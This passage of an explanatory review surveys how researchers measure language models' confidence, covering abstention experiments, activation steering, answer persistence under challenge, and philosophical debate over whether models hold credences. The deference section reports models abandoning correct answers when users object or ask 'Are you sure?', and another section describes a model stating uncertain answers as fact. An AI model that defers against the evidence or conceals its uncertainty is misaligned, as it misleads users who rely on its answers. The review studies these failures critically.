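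The new score also no longer measures the model's own confidence. Hamidieh and colleagues add the model's disagreement with itself to the extra disagreement that appears when other models join the comparison. In the sum, the model's disagreement with itself cancels out, leaving only its disagreement with the others. If one model correctly names Fincher in every run and four less knowledgeable models all name Tarantino, the first model gets the highest possible uncertainty score.

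## The view that confidence shows in what the model does

Stating 95% confidence or repeating an answer fifty times has no consequences for a model. Researchers who infer confidence from behaviour therefore observe whether the model declines to answer when given the option, and how it responds when they dispute its answer.

Experiments on animals, such as the one with the monkeys' sure bet, infer confidence from behaviour. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes another, in which a rodent smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It can then wait for a reward that comes after a variable delay, or leave and start a new trial. Waiting is only worthwhile if the choice was probably right, so an animal that is willing to wait longer shows more confidence.

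Decision theory also gives a reason to judge confidence by choices rather than words. If someone claims to be 95% sure that David Fincher directed a film but refuses to bet on it at even odds, others have reason to doubt the claim. A model's choices also affect users directly. A medical chatbot that withholds low-confidence answers can prevent harm even if it cannot state its confidence as a percentage.

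### What a single choice reveals

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points. If abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), which is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3 and 0.9 when L is 9. If L is 0, answering is not evidence of confidence. A sure reward of s points for abstaining, like the monkeys' sure bet, raises the threshold to (L + s) / (1 + L).

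A single choice therefore gives only a bound on the model's confidence. If the model answers when L is 3, its confidence is above 0.75, but it could be 0.76 or 0.99. A researcher can narrow the range by repeating the question with different penalties. If the model answers when L is 3 and abstains when L is 9, its confidence is between 0.75 and 0.9.

Even this bound holds only if the model treats the stakes as real when it chooses. A rodent that leaves too early misses a reward, but for a language model a three-point penalty is usually just a sentence in the prompt. Researchers can test whether the model responds to the penalty by changing its size and checking whether the model's choices shift as much as the rule predicts.

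Asking a model for betting odds does not solve this problem, because the model still isn't betting. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked for fair odds on answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about causes. With a short prompt, GPT-4o offered even odds 81% of the time, which corresponds to a 50% chance of being right. It then kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the question about odds.

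### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. At first the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, using a temperature fitted on other questions to improve calibration. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to state their confidence.

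They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry". Because the confidence scores came from the first round, the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small improvement given how many questions it skipped. A rise of 0.1 in the calibrated token probability lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. With all predictors on a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But confidence alone left most of GPT-4o's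 choices unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale from 0 (no better than knowing the overall abstention rate) to 1 (perfect prediction).

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. By the rule above, this is how a model should behave if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.3 times the reward for a right one, since 3.3 / 4.3 is about 0.77. The prompt included no such stakes. The calculation assumes that the calibrated token probability is the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, but the researchers had rescaled that probability to fit the correct answers.

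To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues took 500 other questions and pushed Gemma's activations along the direction that separated strong from weak preferences for an answer over abstaining. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions with no push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push, because Gemma then answered questions it would otherwise have declined.

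The effect is large, but part of it follows from the method. The direction came from Gemma's preference for answering over abstaining, so pushing along it should change how often Gemma abstains, even if the direction doesn't represent confidence in the answer. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option in this experiment, so this shift is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain. A better test would use a direction taken from answers Gemma gave before it had the option to abstain.

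In the last part of the study, the prompt set the threshold. It told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and the researchers varied T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, but not in the way the prompt asked. The value of T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. A model with 80% confidence should be undecided when T is 80. GPT-4o was undecided at 46, so it withheld half of its 80% answers even when the prompt required only 46%. It responded to the threshold without accepting it at face value.

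Other models rarely abstained. When Gemma received the same instructions as GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time when T was 100. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions when allowed to. The choices of a model that almost never abstains can't show whether it is very confident or is ignoring the option.

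### Stated confidence and commitment

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability. This was odd, because stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran investigated the difference in a later study of eight models.

Each model answered a question and then rated how likely its answer was to be correct, without being told that a further choice would follow. A later prompt showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The four models that answered without written reasoning were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. They took both the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, giving eight combinations of model and test.

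Kumaran calculated two AUROC values for each signal. The first measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well it separates answers the model later gave from those it withheld. He calls the second value minus the first the "decision–truth gap". A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's choice better than it predicts correctness.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap, range | Decision–truth gap, median |
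|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, calibrated | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, ten phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

The median in the last row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Token probability predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model would stand by it about equally well. Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, but was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

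The gap alone does not establish this, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers each at confidence levels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so that nine, seven, five and three of them are right. It withholds every answer below 0.6. Its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.76, because one of the answers at 0.9 is wrong and three of those at 0.3 are right. The gap is 0.24, although the stated confidence is only an accurate estimate of the chance of being right. Any graded signal that a model compares with a threshold tends to predict the resulting choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

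To rule out this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence. The residual is positive when a model states more confidence than its token probability would suggest and negative when it states less. He argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, the residual should predict nothing. If stated confidence also includes a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

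The results fit the second account. For the ten-phrase scale, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

This analysis is good evidence against noise that affects only the rating, but weaker evidence against an error that affects both the rating and the later decision. Suppose two answers each have a 0.7 chance of being right, but the model misjudges one as 0.9 and the other as 0.5, and withholds anything below 0.6. The misjudgement predicts which answer the model will withhold, but not which one is right. A model that overrated every answer containing a famous name would produce the same pattern. Its stated confidence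 would still be an estimate of correctness, though an inaccurate one. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can count as confidence, and does not claim that stated confidence is something else altogether.

The token probabilities in this study also compare only the listed options, whereas the rating and the decision both concern whether one particular answer is good enough. This shared question may bring the rating and the decision closer together even if the model has no separate readiness to commit.

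#### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four models that reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Across four tests, including one with open-ended questions, it was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. But token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could calculate both. He attributes this to the probabilities of answer tokens saturating after long reasoning. The prompts for the rating and the decision both included the model's written reasoning, so cues in that text may explain some of the link between rating and decision.

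#### Inside the network

Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations to predict whether it would later abstain and whether its answer was right. At the token right after the answer, before Gemma was given the prompt about abstaining, the AUROC was 0.94 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness. At the end of the question, before the options came, the AUROC for abstention was 0.68. So most of the information about the later choice appeared only once Gemma had processed the options and its answer.

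To test whether Gemma uses this information, Kumaran took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence at this token and removed the part it shared with the equivalent direction for token probability. He then shifted Gemma 4's activations along the remaining direction while it was deciding whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only 15% of its answers without steering. Steering along a direction specific to token probability also changed its choices.

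This experiment improves on the earlier steering experiment because the direction came from a stage at which the model had no option to abstain. However, Kumaran ran it on only one model and one test. In Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate. He claims only that the stated number and the later choice depend on a shared internal state, not that the number causes the choice.

### Caution in the prompt and in training

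How often a model abstains is a poor guide to how confident it is. The table shows what three of Kumaran's models did on SimpleQA. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Model | Answers right | Withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 68% | 62% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 59% |
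| GPT-4o | 64% | 72% | 65% | 85% | 80% |

GPT-4o was more accurate than Gemma 4 but withheld nearly five times as many answers. The two models probably apply different thresholds for abstaining, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-4o was far less confident. GPT-4o's choices about when to abstain were the most useful to a user, because it withheld wrong answers considerably more often than right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld both at nearly the same rate.

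The prompt can also move the threshold. Like the earlier study, this one warned the models that some questions had no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. When Kumaran removed the warning and repeated only the final decision, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, although its answers and stated confidence were the same as before. Anyone who inferred confidence from the abstention rate would have concluded that confidence had risen sharply. The decision–truth gap for stated confidence persisted without the warning.

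Training a model to abstain also makes its choices harder to interpret. A model may decline a medical question because its training discouraged answers on that subject, even if its answer would have been right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues mention a method that uses semantic entropy to teach models when to abstain. A model trained this way should abstain more often when its samples disagree, so that pattern would not be independent evidence of confidence.

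Their own results give some reason to think that abstention is more than a learned reaction to certain topics. They summarised the meaning and form of each question in ten numbers, and GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions much better than these numbers did. But the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation among the questions in the measure they used, so they could have missed a habit of declining questions with some more specific feature.

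Commitment is the meaning of self-confidence that best fits these choices. They indicate credence less directly, because the stakes that a model accepts vary with the model and the prompt. The choice has something in common with self-efficacy when a model can decline before giving an answer, as in the study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. It is closer to decision confidence when the model decides whether to submit an answer after seeing it, as in Kumaran's later study.

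### Persistence under challenge

A researcher can also question a model's answer afterwards, instead of offering it the option to abstain. Pawitan and Holmes assumed that a highly confident model would keep its answer and an unsure one would change it. In 2024 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on the 187 questions about causes, 250 arguments that the models had to judge valid or invalid, and 46 statistical puzzles. After every answer, right or wrong, they wrote "Please think again carefully".

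The models were generally more accurate on the answers they kept than on those they changed. But GPT-4 Turbo changed nearly all its answers. On the valid-or-invalid arguments, it changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones. If 65% of its answers were right at first, which is in the range that Pawitan and Holmes report, only about 45% would be right after the challenge. The few answers it kept would be right about 94% of the time. For such a model, keeping an answer would be a good sign that the answer is right, but changing it would be weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

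Pawitan and Holmes warn that this test is misleading if a teacher who knows the answers asks the model to think again only after a mistake. The teacher would see GPT-4 Turbo correct 98% of its errors and conclude that it was excellent at finding them. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler.

How often the models kept their answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a second version of the request, the researchers said that they always ask their models to double-check. They put this request after a question about the model's confidence. On the questions about causes, the share of answers each model kept changed as follows.

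| Model | Kept after "Please think again carefully" | Kept after a confidence question and the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

Mistral went from giving up almost every answer to keeping almost every one. Its initial confidence in the answers can hardly explain this, since the questions were the same and the challenge came afterwards. The simple request may have suggested that the answer was wrong, while the longer one presented the check as routine. Mistral may also have been less likely to contradict the high confidence it had just stated.

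Confidence seems to play some part in whether a model changes its answer. GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers for which it stated at least 95% confidence, compared with 77% of the others. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also cite *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* as correlational evidence that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it later changes its answer.

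### Deference to the user

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, compared two kinds of challenge by giving four models 200 questions on mathematics and reasoning. After each answer they asked "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same starting point, said "You are wrong!" Neither challenge gave a reason to doubt the answer. The table shows how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it corrected.

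| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally accurate. When the models were asked whether they were sure, GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers and Claude lost 7%. When they were told that they were wrong, GPT-5.2 lost 23% and Claude lost 71%. Claude therefore seems much more confident than GPT-5.2 if a researcher uses only the question, and much less confident if the researcher uses only the objection. At least one of the two challenges must measure something other than confidence in the original answer.

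The most likely explanation is deference, which means going along with what the user seems to want. Saadat and Nemzer summarise research by Anthropic which found that people, and the automated systems that stand in for them in training, sometimes rate an agreeable wrong answer above a correct one. Training on such ratings can teach a model to defer. Saadat and Nemzer also describe an earlier experiment, known as FlipFlop, in which challenges such as "Are you sure?" often made models change their answers and become less accurate. These findings make deference plausible, but the test cannot show which part of Claude's or GPT-5.2's training was responsible.

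Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all its right answers under both challenges. Saadat and Nemzer say this matches its well-calibrated stated confidence, but their score does not support the comparison. They asked for a confidence from 1 to 100, added it to the total if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. A model that got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, and stated 100 every time, would score 16,900 − 3,100 = 13,800. Gemini scored 13,795, which it could have reached with almost no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

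Their method also misses any switch from one wrong answer to another, because they recorded only whether the second answer was right. The test therefore shows how often the models change right answers, but not whether they change them less often than wrong ones.

Giving way is not always a sign of low confidence or of a wish to please. Suppose that a model's credence in its answer is 0.8, and that users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right falls to

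(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

A model that treats its users as highly reliable should drop its answer when a user objects, if it has a better alternative, even if it was fairly confident a moment before. Saadat and Nemzer objected after every answer, so their objections carried no information, but the models could not detect this. To infer a model's original confidence from whether it keeps its answer, a researcher would need to know how reliable the model treats the user as being.

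## The view that no signal measures a confidence the model has

Measuring a model's confidence from its probabilities, statements, samples or choices assumes that the model has some confidence to measure. Sceptics and deflationists both question this assumption, for different reasons. A sceptic thinks that "this model is 80% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" may well be false, because nobody has shown that models have such states or that the usual signals track them. A deflationist thinks the sentence can be useful even if the model has no such state, because it means only that about 80% of answers with this score are right.

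Keeling and Street set out the sceptical position in three claims: researchers mean their attributions of confidence literally, it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and current techniques may not track those credences even if they exist. If all three claims are correct, many published statements about models' confidence could be false, including those based on well-calibrated scores.

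### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

When researchers write that a model is 75% confident in a proposition, they appear to describe a fact about the model, and they support this with measurements. Keeling and Street take this as a reason to read such statements literally unless another reading fits better, and they consider two alternatives.

On one non-literal reading of researchers' claims, "confidence" is shorthand for token probability. But a token probability concerns which token follows a piece of text, while researchers attribute confidence in propositions about many subjects, such as films. On another, the deflationary reading, researchers are only eliciting useful numbers. Keeling and Street reject this as an account of what researchers mean because it doesn't fit their stated goal of building honest systems, but they allow that some researchers may not intend their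 words literally.

The more recent *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) supports the literal reading. It examines whether language models believe their own answers, treating confidence as a degree of belief that should change with the evidence. It reports high confidence when a model receives evidence that fits the question and low confidence when the evidence is irrelevant. But it defines belief as a "quantitative and functional variable", which may be less than what people usually mean by a belief.

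### Mental states or patterns of choice

What it takes for a model to have credences depends on which of the two usual views of credence is right. Mentalists treat credences as real mental states, and behaviourists derive them from preferences. Suppose a woman would rather receive $10 if Fincher directed *Fight Club* than $10 if a fair coin lands heads. Her credence that he directed it is then above 0.5. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility with one definite set of probabilities. One rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Behaviourists hold that having credences consists only of having preferences that obey these rules.

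Keeling and Street think researchers mean confidence in the mentalist sense. Researchers usually cite stated percentages and repeated answers, not the consistent choices a behaviourist would look for. They also hope that confidence will give them insight into how a model processes a question, which a summary of its choices could not do. Keeling and Street add that researchers seem to mean the same kind of state that people have. This requires that both a computer and a brain can have that state, for example because it is defined by its role in a system's processing, but it does not require the model to be conscious.

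### From abilities to credences

A model's own reports are weak evidence that it has credences, since it may only be imitating how people write. Keeling and Street leave open the possibility that reports could count as evidence in the right circumstances.

Keeling and Street find an inference to the best explanation more promising. A model can move through a simulated environment by giving commands such as "move left", then describe the layout from the feedback it received. The best explanation may be that it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are. But Keeling and Street consider this conclusion premature, because statistical patterns in language might also explain the ability. Even if the model does represent the layout, the representation need not include degrees of confidence, just as a street map shows where the station is without showing how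 sure the mapmaker was.

Some critics go further and argue that a model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them achieve it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that chatbots are later trained on other objectives too. These replies rebut one argument against credences in models but give no reason to think that models have them.

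The sceptic's third claim rests on the measurement problems already described: the gap between tokens and propositions, the effects of temperature and sampling rules, and the randomness in any stated number. Keeling and Street add that these problems are connected. The same output probabilities determine how often a model gives each answer and which percentage it prints, so a distortion in them can affect several signals at once. Agreement between the signals is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be.

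### The case for treating confidence as a prediction

A deflationist can accept all of this and still use the scores. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) takes this approach to models' assertions. A model's assertion to a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday is unjustified if the model has no access to tracking data, and one can say so without deciding what the model believes. DeVilling also states that models have no beliefs, but the deflationary position requires only that a score's usefulness not depend on whether they do.

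There is good evidence that a signal can be useful without measuring a confidence the model has. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparison between models predicted errors better than a model's agreement with itself, although it does not measure the model's own confidence. A nurse who uses a score to decide which answers to check needs to know how often answers with that score are wrong, and test questions with known answers can show this.

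Keeling and Street object that many researchers want more than calibration. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, hope to train systems that faithfully evaluate their own confidence, and Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of history questions and 60% of chemistry questions, and states exactly those percentages. A model that copied both her answers and her percentages would be perfectly calibrated, but the percentages would reflect her confidence rather than its own. If it copied only the percentages and gave its own answers, with 70% right in each subject, its stated confidence would be 20 points too high in history and 10 points too low in chemistry. A calibration test can therefore expose some imitation, but not when the model also copies the answers.

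This argument is strong on what honesty requires but weaker on what every confidence score means, because a research team can hope for an honest system and still publish a number that only predicts errors. It also doesn't affect someone who never had honesty as a goal. The nurse can rely on the imitating model's 90% as long as the model keeps copying the expert's answers too.

Deflationists can also keep part of the goal of honesty. Keeling and Street quote a distinction, from a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, between giving accurate information, which doesn't require a mental state, and being honest about one's internal state. DeVilling describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but states every answer as fact. Its scores are calibrated, but a user who sees only the text will be misled 30% of the time. A developer can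 fix this by making the wording match the scores, whether or not the scores measure a confidence the model has.

The deflationary reading limits what can be said about deception. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so tests for it presuppose that models have beliefs. A deflationist can say that a model's stated confidence of 95% is too high, but not that the model is hiding its doubts.

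### What probes can show about belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the network. Economists can elicit a person's credences by paying her according to how accurate her forecasts are, but a model cannot receive money, and money may not motivate it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network, and they cannot examine or change a brain that completely.

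The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that receives the network's activations but not the text that produced them. The researcher trains it on activations from sentences known to be true or false, then tests whether it can classify new sentences. If it can, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a belief-like representation should meet four standards, each of which is a matter of degree.

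- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- **Coherence.** They should be consistent with one another and survive rephrasing. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
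- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe measures. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that classified true and false statements well, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The original probes had probably detected a property that coincided with truth in the data. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

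Coherence doesn't solve the problem by itself, because what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as what is true. A researcher can, however, test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even if nobody knows which. The evidence on uniformity is also discouraging, though Herrmann and Levinstein call that evidence weak. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction separating true statements from false ones differed between closely related types of sentence, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

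Keeling and Street note that a probe's success doesn't show that the model assigns a degree of belief to each proposition. A probe may output 0.8 for a sentence, but that number is the probe's estimate, fitted to the researcher's labels. The same limit applies to the classifier Cacioli trained on Gemma 3 4B's activations.

### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

Testing whether a representation meets the standard of use requires intervening on it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false made it choose the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief.

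The steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B apply this method to confidence. Steering changed how often the model abstained and how much confidence it stated, so the altered states help produce this behavior. In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering the activations just after the answer changed the confidence rating, but steering them at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on it. They checked that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe", so the direction they found was not simply one for cautious language.

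This meets part of the sceptic's demand, since a mentalist requires credences to cause behaviour and these states do. But the interventions may have changed more than confidence. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues estimated that about 26% of the effect came from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence, similar to the shift in a person who becomes more cautious without changing her mind about the answer.

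A deeper problem is what the state represents, if anything. Millière and Buckner argue that decoding a state and intervening on it cannot show whether it is a representation or just a link in a causal chain, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. In their example, flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. When a bee triggers it, the state is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "fly or bee". Philosophers usually settle such cases by asking what the state is for, which depends on the process that selected it.

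Suppose Gemma wrongly names a famous director and the state after its answer is high. If the state's function is to estimate correctness, its estimate is wrong, but if it only registers that the name is familiar, it is accurate. It could still make the model state high confidence and decline to abstain in the second case, and steering would have the same effect in both. Millière and Buckner report an argument that training on human preferences selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, which could help decide between the two interpretations. If a state survived training because it helped the model avoid errors, that would be a good reason to think it is about correctness. Applying this argument to Gemma would require showing that its state arose this way.

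### One number behind many choices

Smolin and Wilder look only at behaviour, the opposite of Herrmann and Levinstein's approach. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

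They then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16. For the yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and fitted α and β separately for each type of decision. If α is 3.47 and β is 5, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 1/3. It says yes 97% of the time when z is 0.5 and 3% of the time when z is 0.2. This is close to how someone with a credence of z would act if told to say yes above a threshold of 1/3.

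For the most capable models, the inferred number predicted outputs that the researchers had held back. It ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways: as an instruction to act above a probability of 1/3, as a bet that wins two points or loses one, and as a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. All three should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had nearly the same threshold in all three versions.

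This is close to the evidence that Keeling and Street said a behaviourist would need. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking mainly inside the network, since they wrote when models' behaviour was more limited. But it falls short of Savage's method, where an observer works out both a person's probabilities and her desires from her preferences. Here the prompt supplied the payoffs, and the models may have been following instructions without wanting anything.

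A mentalist's stronger reply is that a hospital's risk formula with an adjustable threshold would also make choices that a single number explains, yet few people would say that the formula believes anything about the patient. The models do more than such a formula, because the fitted relationship also predicted the most capable models' choices in a subject left out of the fitting. Smolin and Wilder still accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and deny that models have beliefs.

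Their results also concern credences about patients, players and experiments rather than confidence in the model's own answers. It is unclear what has these credences. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on which piece of reasoning came first. If those probabilities express a credence, it belongs partly to a particular conversation rather than to the model itself.

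### Evidence that would move each side

A sceptic should become less sceptical if researchers found one internal state that came in degrees and met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Raising its level for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" should lower its level for "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*" and change the model's related bets, abstentions and advice. These effects should also depend on the stakes, since credences guide behaviour only in combination with desires. Researchers could test this by steering the state while varying the penalty for a wrong answer. If the state is a credence, the same amount of steering should change the model's choice when the penalty makes the decision close, and make little difference when the penalty is trivial or enormous.

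Researchers could also test the familiarity explanation by comparing obscure truths that a model reliably gets right with famous names that it reliably gets wrong. A state that was high for the famous names and low for the obscure truths would support the sceptic, even if it predicted correctness well on ordinary questions, where familiar answers tend to be right.

The truth may lie between the two positions. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs without sharing all the features of human ones. If models have only these, many claims about their credences would be false when read literally, as Keeling and Street read them, but the claims would still refer to real states of the models.

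Deflationists make a claim about what users need, so the discovery of a credence would not refute them. They would have reason to change their practice if a score based on an internal state kept working on new subjects and new kinds of decision where scores fitted to past accuracy failed. Ma and colleagues saw recalibration fail badly in this way when they applied a curve fitted to one model to another. If an outside predictor did as well as the internal score on unfamiliar questions, a company that only wanted to flag doubtful answers would have no reason to look for a credence.

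## Whether the signals agree, and which best predicts a correct answer

If token probability, stated confidence and sample agreement all measured the same confidence, they would rise and fall together from one question to the next. All three would be high for *Fight Club* and low for a film the model barely knew. A deflationist doesn't need them to agree and asks only which one best predicts a correct answer. Researchers have tested both whether the signals agree and which predicts best, and their results depend heavily on how they measured each signal.

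### Agreement from question to question

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models completed eight tasks with listed options, ranging from judging grammar to general knowledge, and the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated the chosen option's share of the total probability of the listed options. On two further tasks with free-form answers, they compared stated confidence with semantic entropy.

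On single questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was 0.135. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.135, one score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

The researchers also averaged each signal over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, and found a much higher correlation of 0.48 between the averages. A small example shows how averaging can hide disagreement. Model A gives its answers to two questions token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, but states 70% confidence in the first and 50% in the second. Model B gives its answers 0.9 and 1.0, but states 100% and 90%. Each model states more confidence in the answer with the lower token probability,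 so the correlation within each model is −1. But the averages of the two signals match exactly, at 0.6 for Model A and 0.95 for Model B.

Something similar happened in the real data. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, had higher averages on both signals than base models, which have only learned to predict text. The two averages correlated at 0.26 among the base models alone and at about zero among the instruction-tuned models. Much of the 0.48 correlation therefore reflects a difference between the two kinds of model, which doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

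### Crowded scores

A low correlation does not prove that the signals measure different things, because it also falls when scores crowd together. Suppose that a model's stated confidence is its token probability plus a random error. The correlation between the two is then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

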